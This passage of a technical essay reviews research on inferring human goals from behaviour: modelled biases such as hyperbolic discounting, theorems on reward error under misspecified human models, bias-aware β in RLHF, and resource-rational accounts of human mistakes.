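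*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post on the same problem, describes an agent simple enough that we can know its whole program. It presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The same program fits three different accounts of what pressing X does. Pressing X could override the agent's wish to press button 0, like coercive brain surgery. It could free the agent to press button 1, like release from a tiresome obligation. Or it could change which button the agent enjoys pressing.

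Advertising raises this problem in practice. If a manipulative advert makes people buy a product, a system that assumes buyers are rational will conclude that they wanted it.

### Writing known mistakes into the model

Inferring goals from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes two familiar mistakes in its model of the planner, false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting.

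A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient she is. If k is 1 and we measure the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to her now, so she takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

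Evans and colleagues model agents who walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her route makes little sense whichever she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. A model with only random error has to treat her route as noise. Evans and colleagues' model allows for Alice being naive, meaning she doesn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts will be when she is next to them. Beth, a sophisticated agent, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid it.

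Their program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and works out how probable each is given the route. Unless Alice's choices are very noisy, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it. But she can't value it much more, or she wouldn't have stopped. Beth may instead have taken her detour because she wanted the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

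In a further test, the same person ate doughnuts at two lunches and took the detour to the café at a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 71 participants, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

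The last result only weakly supports the program, because the margin of error of 7 percentage points makes an even split quite possible. The experiments also compare the program only with onlookers' opinions about a fictional walker. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard.

The program can rank the café higher because its designers decided to treat the walker's undiscounted utilities as her real values and her impatience as a mistake. Another designer could count the impatience as part of her values, and her choices of lunch would be consistent with either view.

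We can learn preferences from some kinds of decision with weaker assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, to learn how she weighs treating a healthy patient against missing an illness. It shows that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain, and that we can then recover her exact preferences even if she doesn't decide optimally. By Theorem 1, no method can do this for every possible planner, so the result must depend on limits to how she can go wrong.

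### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a system that knows only some of them may apply the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

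Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares of each grid. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and the others included naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. They trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's behaviour from a map and its rewards, then adjusted the rewards until the network reproduced the behaviour they had observed.

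The researchers tried two ways round the impossibility result. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. In the second, they had no known rewards for the demonstrators, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

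| How the planner was chosen | Average over 12 demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network, learned from a perfect-planner start | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network, learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% |

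On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately, but that word is too strong for their full set of results. The exact algorithm did recover about 10 percentage points more than the learned networks from the perfect demonstrator. It also did better with every biased demonstrator that had no noise, even though it wasn't designed for their biases. With noise, however, it sometimes failed badly, recovering 8.7% from the noisy but otherwise perfect demonstrator, compared with about 91% for the learned networks.

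The network that learned from scratch shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves on new maps 72% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact algorithm predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered nearly all the reward.

More recent work has largely overcome the technical obstacle. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner, using examples in which both behaviour and rewards are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object, when the only clues to the goal were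 gestures reaching towards the target. The resulting policies got 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward.

The method needs examples whose true rewards are known, and people must behave the same way during training and afterwards. Schwarzer and colleagues know the true rewards because they work in simulation. Rewards are nearly as certain in games. In Rawat and Rust's example, a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and fixing this reward makes it possible to infer the server's beliefs. We have no comparable data on what smokers want from life. If the people labelling the examples believed that smokers value smoking, the network would learn to infer that they do.

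### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for claims that we can't deduce from observation alone, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Evans and colleagues, for example, assumed that impatience is a mistake. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that some of people's goals are known or that people plan fairly well.

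Accurate prediction can't replace these assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a preference stance, which we take to find out what people want and help them get it. A model can predict a person's actions and still be wrong about what she wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person has some chance of taking every action, there is always a reward function that makes a Boltzmann-type model fit her behaviour, but it may not be her own.

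Shah and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, who warned in 2017 that the wrong model of a person's mistakes can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Long plans show why good predictions don't protect against this. If someone spends 99 days on tedious revision and sits an exam on day 100, a system that models her as enjoying tedium predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days. A system that models her as preparing for the exam predicts only one more day correctly, and a small error elsewhere in its model could cancel that advantage. But only the second system would offer her a quicker way to prepare.

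Normative assumptions can come from the way people judge each other. We often agree about who is making a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. But this agreement has limits, and they cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also consider resource rationality, which could explain many apparent mistakes as good uses of limited thinking, but they expect it to be extremely difficult to apply.

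Asking the smoker what she wants would not be enough to separate her mistakes from her values, because her answer is also behaviour, and some planner would make her say "I want to quit" whatever her goals were. Answers to such questions can also change with the order in which we ask them. Giving her words more weight than her smoking is a normative assumption, though most of us would accept it in this case.

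## How wrong is the inferred goal when the human model is wrong?

A woman can have a snack two minutes away or dinner twelve minutes away. The snack is worth 1 to her and the dinner is worth 3. She is short-sighted and discounts rewards by 20% for each minute of delay, so the snack seems worth 0.64 to her now and the dinner 0.21. By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she goes to dinner 39% of the time. If she discounted by 2% a minute, the snack would seem worth 0.96 and the dinner 2.35, and she would go to dinner 80% of the time.

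Suppose a system is given the snack's true value but wrongly assumes the 2% rate. It can account for how often she settles for the snack only by adjusting its estimate of the dinner's value, and the estimate that fits best is 0.67. If the system could bring her either meal straight away, it would bring the snack. The table shows how the inferred value depends on her true rate.

| Her true discount per minute | How often she chooses dinner | Dinner's inferred value |
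|---|---|---|
| 2%, as the system assumes | 80% | 3.00 |
| 3% | 76% | 2.68 |
| 10% | 51% | 1.27 |
| 20% | 39% | 0.67 |

(The example takes it for granted that her impatience is a mistake, which her behaviour alone can't show.)

In this case, a slightly wrong human model leads to a slightly wrong inferred goal. Whether that holds in general matters because no human model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

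### A discouraging theorem and an encouraging one

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems that seem to conflict. Both describe the reward function by one or more numbers, called parameters, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one, averaged over what the person really does. It is 0 when the model is exactly right. In the dinner example, it is 0.006 if the woman's true rate is 3% and 0.40 if it is 20%.

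One discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a dial. It shows that for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a person could exist whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

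Hong and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a dial with settings from 0 to 1. The person's goal is a number θ, also between 0 and 1, and she likes low settings if θ is low and high settings if θ is high. Her θ is almost 0, but she wildly overrates a sliver of settings next to 1. If the system sees her choose only 1, it infers that θ is about 1. The sliver is so narrow that the system's model of her is almost perfectly accurate. She would also hardly ever choose a setting there, even though the sliver contains her "most likely" setting, meaning the one with the highest probability density. Hong and colleagues concede that the construction is adversarial, since it puts the person's quirks at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

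Their encouraging theorem limits the error on average over data sets:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. It can therefore have only one peak.

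Hong and colleagues illustrate the assumption with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. The assumption fails in a simple grid they also describe. The value of moving up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, so moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up may have a very low θ or a very high one, and a small error in the model could switch the inference from one to the other.

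With unlimited data, the bound follows from scoring each possible reward by the average log probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices. By the definition of divergence, the true reward scores D less than a perfect model would. The inferred reward has the highest score of any reward, but no higher than a perfect model's, so it scores at most D more than the true reward. By strong log-concavity, a reward at distance d from the inferred reward scores at least (c/2) × d² less. So if d is the distance between the true and inferred rewards, (c/2) × d² is at most D, which is the theorem.

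We can check the bound using the dinner example. If the dinner's value must lie between 0 and 4, c is about 0.056. When the woman's true rate is 3%, the theorem limits the error in the dinner's value to 0.45, and the actual error is 0.32. When her true rate is 20%, the theorem doesn't rule out any value in the range. The theorem is therefore useful only for models that are nearly right, which excludes the model we started with.

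Hong and colleagues also limit D itself for short-sighted people. If γ and γ′ are the assumed and true discount factors (0.98 for a 2% rate), A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward, then D is at most

2 × A × R × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

The upper bound on D is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the upper bound is 500. In the dinner example, the same two discount factors give a D of 0.006.

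The theorem also assumes that a true reward exists and that a correct model would recover it uniquely from the data. The first assumption may not hold for someone forced to choose between options she can't rank.

### Grids and lunar landers

Hong and colleagues simulated people walking around 8-by-4 grids to test whether ordinary mistakes in the human model have effects like those of the adversarial ones. A person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Lava squares were worth nothing and trapped her, and 30% of the time she moved in a direction she hadn't chosen. The system inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

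Some of the simulated people were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too often. Others underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too boldly, which should make the system overvalue the goal. In all three grids, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations. Simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their thrusters, or who hadn't finished learning to fly, produced the same pattern as the walkers.

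Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads away from the middle. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. They then tried a series of human models, from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the imitation, and no small model error caused a large reward error.

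These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in that the system had to infer only one number and already knew that the player wanted to land on a pad. In the test with human data, the last model in the series was also the source of the data, so the inference had to be good by the end, but the test also showed that it improved steadily along the way.

### When the reward function could be anything

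Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the system knows the form of the goal, so a reward function can give any number to any move. They assume the system has unlimited data. They call two reward functions equivalent if both rank all policies, or complete ways of behaving, in the same order. They also use a weaker test, which requires only that both have the same best policies.

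If a system assumes that people choose perfectly, any departure from that model can lead it to infer a reward with the wrong best policies. The Boltzmann model tolerates more error. A wrong β only scales the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If we care only about the best policies, even the formula can be wrong, as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. The short-sighted woman fails this condition because she usually chooses the snack.

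The guarantee fails under both tests if the model has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a reward that is not nearly correct. In 2023 they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

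For example, suppose the driver from earlier receives a bonus of 9,800 when she enters a town and repays 10,000 when she leaves one step later. At a discount factor of 0.98, the repayment is worth 9,800 when she enters, so the two cancel, and a system that assumes 0.98 may include the bonuses in the inferred reward. But at a discount factor of 0.97, the repayment is worth only 9,700, so every visit is worth 100. Anyone who used the inferred reward to plan with a discount factor of 0.97 would tour the towns and skip a dinner worth 3. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem, because the bonuses can be as large as we like.

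Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, a tiny change in behaviour can produce almost the largest possible reward error. Their result seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' because the two groups measure reward errors differently.

Suppose a woman with β = 1 chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, so tea is worth 0.004 more to her. If a small error makes the system treat this as 49.9%, it infers that coffee is worth 0.004 more. The inferred difference is off by 0.008, so the squared distance is 0.000064, which is negligible. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC measure, which removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. Two reward functions that rank policies the same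 way are at distance 0, and two that are exact opposites are at distance 1. By this measure, the system's error about tea is as large as possible. If the system had instead doubled every reward, the squared distance could be huge, but the STARC distance would be 0.

Neither measure suits every purpose. A system that always brought this woman coffee would have her preference backwards, but with β = 1 she would hardly mind. If her β were really 0.001, though, the same 50.1% would mean that tea was worth 4 more to her than coffee, and the mistake would matter. A small squared distance is reassuring only if we know the scale of her rewards.

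The two groups also ask for different guarantees. Hong and colleagues average over data sets and need strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate criticise as an opaque condition that nobody has shown to be typical. Skalse and Abate require the inference to work for every reward function, including ones with very large bonuses that cancel. They acknowledge that ruling out such functions could avoid some of their negative results. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

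I think the practical effect of a wrong human model depends on how much designers already know about the goal. If they know its form and need only a few numbers, as in Lunar Lander, a roughly correct human model may be good enough. RLHF reward models are at the other extreme. They are large neural networks in which different weights can produce identical scores, so they violate Hong and colleagues' assumption that there is a single best answer.

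### Options the person never had

A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a diner's favourite dish is fish, but the restaurant has run out, so she orders soup. A system that doesn't know about the shortage infers that she likes soup more than fish.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). Some did no harm on average, but others led a robot to believe the opposite of what it should have. No value of β would correct the inference about the fish, because the diner made no mistake.

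### Mistakes that make goals easier to infer

A perfectly rational person can be harder to learn from than a noisy one. A perfectly rational diner who discounts by 2% a minute always walks to the dinner, whether it is worth 2 or 3, so we can't tell from her choices which value is right. A noisy diner with β = 1 goes 65% of the time if the dinner is worth 2 and 80% of the time if it is worth 3, so we can work out the value after watching enough of her choices.

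Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that systematic mistakes can help in the same way. The Bellman equation sets the value of a situation equal to the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They change one part of this equation at a time to model different kinds of irrational people. For instance, they lower the discount factor to model someone short-sighted and inflate the probability of good outcomes to model an optimist.

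The simulated people acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. A system that knew a person's exact bias observed up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. For every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory, the system learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one at at least one strength of the bias. Optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

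The benefit also depends on having the right model. When the system treated biased people as if they were only noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A system given the correct type of bias but only a rough estimate of its strength still did better than one that assumed noise. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

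People who are still learning a task also reveal information about their preferences, as long as they keep making mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses two kinds of learner, one of which is a no-regret learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. If such a learner ends up watching only thrillers, we know that thrillers are her favourite films, but not whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them. No method for inferring this learner's preferences can guarantee that its average error about the rewards of all the options will shrink.

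The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula using her own estimates of the rewards, which approach the truth over time. The system can then infer the rewards from how often she has chosen each option so far. If her total error over T choices grows like √T, the system's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, and its average error shrinks towards zero. But the system has to know β, and the guarantee weakens if she rarely tries some options. The paper proves these results but doesn't test them on people. It also notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need perfect estimates of the rewards, which people with limited time and attention don't have.

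### Is it enough to tune β?

In Skalse and Abate's analysis a wrong β is harmless, but they assume unlimited data and a single β for every choice. With little data, overestimating β makes a system too confident in the preferences it infers. Suppose a woman with β = 1 values tea above coffee by 1, and the system starts by treating this and the reverse as equally likely. In three choices, she picks coffee at least twice 18% of the time. If she picks coffee twice and tea once, the system puts the probability that she prefers coffee at 73% if it assumes β = 1, and at more than 99% if it assumes β = 5.

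*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found that overestimating β could severely damage reward inference. It recommends fitting β separately to each type of feedback, because people may find it harder to demonstrate a task than to compare two attempts at it. Fitting β helped even when people had systematic biases.

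A single β can't correct an error that most people make. If three-quarters of labellers prefer the wrong one of two answers, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, q, that the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

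β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − q))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with q = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, and one with q = 0.6 gets 0.002. Since a comparison with β near zero has almost no effect on training, the method comes close to deleting suspect comparisons.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. One is the conjunction fallacy, as when people think a former student activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers paired an unbiased answer to each question with a biased one, and simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then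 trained the language model Mistral-7B on these labels and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Training | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | about 10% | about 2% |
| β set for each comparison | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The gain over the untrained model on BRU wasn't statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions. On CogBias the method still reached 53.5% when five labels in six favoured the biased answer. Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all failed, as expected from the arithmetic above. Judging the labeller's choice, and not just the question, also mattered. On BRU, the method gave 55% unbiased answers when β depended on the chosen answer, but only 9% when β depended solely on whether the question invited a mistake.

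The method worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the CogBias judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong. The information about which choices were mistakes came from the judge and those examples, not from the labellers' choices.

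Probability theory can settle whether the activist is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, but there is no comparable standard for whether a labeller should prefer a blunt reply to a tactful one. If she prefers the blunt reply, a judge that lowered β would be overriding her taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. A judge that is wrong about nearly a fifth of the CogBias pairs can't reliably keep to that limit.

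## How do resource-rational models derive mistakes from limited thinking?

Evans and colleagues had to write each bias into their program by hand, and Horter and colleagues needed a judge that could recognise each one. Even with a long list of biases, we can't predict which mistake to expect in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest deriving the mistakes from one principle instead, resource rationality. This is the hypothesis that people use their limited thinking in the way that best balances the quality of the result against the time and effort thinking takes. If it is right, we can work out which shortcuts suit a situation, and then which errors those shortcuts cause.

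### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually can't find the best option because there are too many to compare. A shopper who can take or leave each of 30 items has more than a billion possible baskets, and comparing one a second would take her 34 years. She can't simply judge the items one by one if the value of one depends on the others, as pasta is worth more with sauce. The problem is far worse in chess, where Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a program designed to find the perfect move may take 10^50 times too long to find it.

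Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the remaining five.

We can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, with an unlimited supply to view and scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each viewing takes time that she values at 2 points. If she has already found a flat that scores 80, the next one will beat it one time in five, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is 2 points, which only just makes up for the time. She should therefore take the first flat that scores 80 or more. If she valued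 the time at 8 points, the level would fall to 60. Someone who knew every flat in town would see her repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, because she favours flats that she happens to see early.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed Simon's idea in a different direction. He and his colleagues study fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information and computation. One of these, take-the-best, compares two options on the most important feature and moves to the next only if they tie.

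Suppose a good location adds 4 points to a flat's value, good light adds 2 and a balcony adds 1. A flat with a good location then beats one without, even if the other has good light and a balcony. Take-the-best therefore always picks the same flat as adding up all the points, with less work. If each feature were worth 1 point, the rule would often pick the wrong flat. Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. A simple rule can even beat a complicated one that uses more data but uses it less well.

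On this view, a rule can be good without being the best possible. The resource-rational view is the stronger claim that people's rules are close to the best available to them, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, note a long debate about whether satisficing is optimisation under constraints or whether optimisation is the wrong concept.

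One result suggests the two views can work together. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best strategy for choosing among several bets whose payoffs are hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the program found a mixture of satisficing and take-the-best that nobody had described before. A player using this strategy looks only at what each bet pays under the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used it on the kinds of problem for which it was best.

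### The best procedure a person can run

The core definition compares mental procedures, which include rules such as take-the-best as well as longer calculations. Of all the procedures h that a person's brain can run, the resource-rational one maximises

E[U(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

The first term is the expected utility of whatever the procedure leads her to do. The cost is what she gives up by spending time and mental effort on this decision instead of something else.

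Computer scientists had already defined a similar standard for machines, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. It can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournaments. They also prove a theorem for decisions whose value falls by the same amount, c, with every second that passes. If procedure i gives a result of average quality q(i) and takes t(i) seconds, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q(i) − c × t(i).

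One objection is that finding the best procedure for a decision may be harder than the decision itself, and deciding how to find it would take still more thought, and so on. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging a program on all the situations it will meet, so that nobody has to optimise the thinking behind each decision. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the search for good procedures, but that we shouldn't expect perfect results because these processes are limited too.

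### What is another thought worth?

Suppose a woman compares two jobs by imagining a day in each, and one such mental sample favours the better job 70% of the time. If she takes three samples and goes with the majority, she chooses correctly 78.4% of the time, because all three favour the better job with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

If the jobs are 10 units of utility apart, the improvement of 8.4 percentage points is worth 0.84 units. She should commit to the two extra samples only if taking them uses up less than 0.84 units in total. Going from three samples to five raises her accuracy to 83.7%, which is worth only another 0.53 units. If each sample uses up 0.3 units, three samples are better than one or five. If the jobs are 100 units apart and each sample still uses up 0.3 units, five are better than three.

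In this example, the Boltzmann formula would fit her choices with β = 0.085 after one sample and β = 0.129 after three. So her β rises when she has a reason to think harder, whereas the standard model keeps it fixed.

Edward Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 how many samples, or imagined outcomes, a person should draw per decision to earn the most reward over many decisions. Lieder and Griffiths report that a single sample is best if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining the action. If an option pays off 70% of the time, someone who decides on one sample will choose it about 70% of the time. People often match probabilities like this, although choosing the better option every time would pay more. As the theory predicts, they choose it more often when more money is at stake.

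Stopping early can also bias estimates in one direction. Someone who estimates a quantity by adjusting an initial guess, and stops when further adjustments aren't worth the effort, will usually end up too close to that guess.

But people don't always stop gathering evidence at the best moment. In experiments where they judge whether more dots are moving left or right, for example, they gather more evidence than would maximise their rewards.

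### The Boltzmann formula as a cost of thinking

Ortega and Braun treat thinking as a move away from habit. Without any thought, a person would choose option x with probability q(x). After thinking, she chooses it with probability p(x). The cost of thinking is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, so she picks the p that maximises

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)).

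The logarithm follows from their assumptions that less probable outcomes cost more to reach, and that reaching an outcome in two steps costs the same in total as reaching it in one. For example, narrowing eight equally likely options down to one takes three halvings, so it must cost three times as much as narrowing two down to one.

To find the best p, define

p*(x) = q(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(x) × exp(β × U(x)) over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) × (ln Z + ln(p*(x) / q(x))). If we substitute this for U(x) in the quantity she maximises, the terms in q cancel and we get

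(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / p*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the best she can do.

If her habit is to choose uniformly at random, q is the same for every option and cancels out of p*, leaving the Boltzmann formula. The rationality parameter β now has a meaning, because 1/β is the amount of utility she gives up for each unit of thinking.

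If the habit is not uniform, the same effort of thinking biases errors towards the habitual choice. Suppose tea is worth 1 more to a woman than coffee, and β = 1. With a uniform habit, she chooses tea 73% of the time. If her habit is to take coffee nine times out of ten, she chooses tea only 23% of the time, even though she is making the best trade-off between the value of her drink and the effort of thinking. With the same habit and β = 3, she chooses tea 69% of the time.

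Habits can also solve the problem of the red and blue buses. If the commuter's habit gives half the probability to the car and a quarter to each bus, and all three are equally good, she follows her habit and the car keeps its share. Ortega and Braun point out that adding an option may change both q and β. The drawback of this flexibility is that the modeller still has to specify the new habit.

The cost function is also a strong assumption. It depends only on how far her choices move from her habit, not on how hard the problem is. It assigns the same cost to learning whether 7 or 5 is larger as to learning which of two long multiplications gives the larger answer, if her starting and final probabilities are the same. Ortega and Braun leave its connection with computing time and memory to later work. The Boltzmann model is therefore a special case of resource rationality only under this cost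 function and a uniform habit.

### Deciding what to notice

A closely related theory, rational inattention, derives mistakes from people's limited attention for learning about the world. Christopher Sims, who proposed it in 2003, assumed that people divide this attention among facts in the best way they can. They may fail to react even to information that is free. For example, someone who hasn't been watching her bank balance may not cut her spending as it falls.

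Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this theory gives a formula of the same form as Ortega and Braun's. In their version, the habit is how often the person chooses each option on average across all the situations she might be in. She sets it as well as she can, so it is no longer arbitrary. If the options look alike before she attends to them, the habit is uniform and the result is again the Boltzmann formula.

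They also showed that a new option can make an old one more popular, which no random utility model with fixed utilities allows. For instance, a man can go to the cinema, which is worth 5 to him, or for a walk, which is worth 6 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Half of all days are dry, and checking the forecast lowers his utility by 1. Checking would raise the value of his outing by only 0.5 on average, so he always goes to the cinema. Then a bus service to a waterfall opens, and a trip there is worth 12 in the rain and −12 in dry weather. Checking the forecast is now worthwhile, so he checks it and goes for a walk on dry days.

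The target was always better than the beer decoy, so the decoy gave nobody a reason to pay attention comparable to the one the waterfall gave him. This argument therefore doesn't obviously explain the attraction effect.

### Imagining extreme outcomes

A driver who judges a risky manoeuvre by imagining ten typical outcomes will miss a one-in-a-thousand accident 99% of the time. She could use her few samples better by imagining serious outcomes more often than they happen, then giving each one less weight to correct for this. Lieder and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people sample in roughly this way. In a simple version of their model, the probability of imagining an outcome is proportional to its real probability multiplied by the size of its gain or loss.

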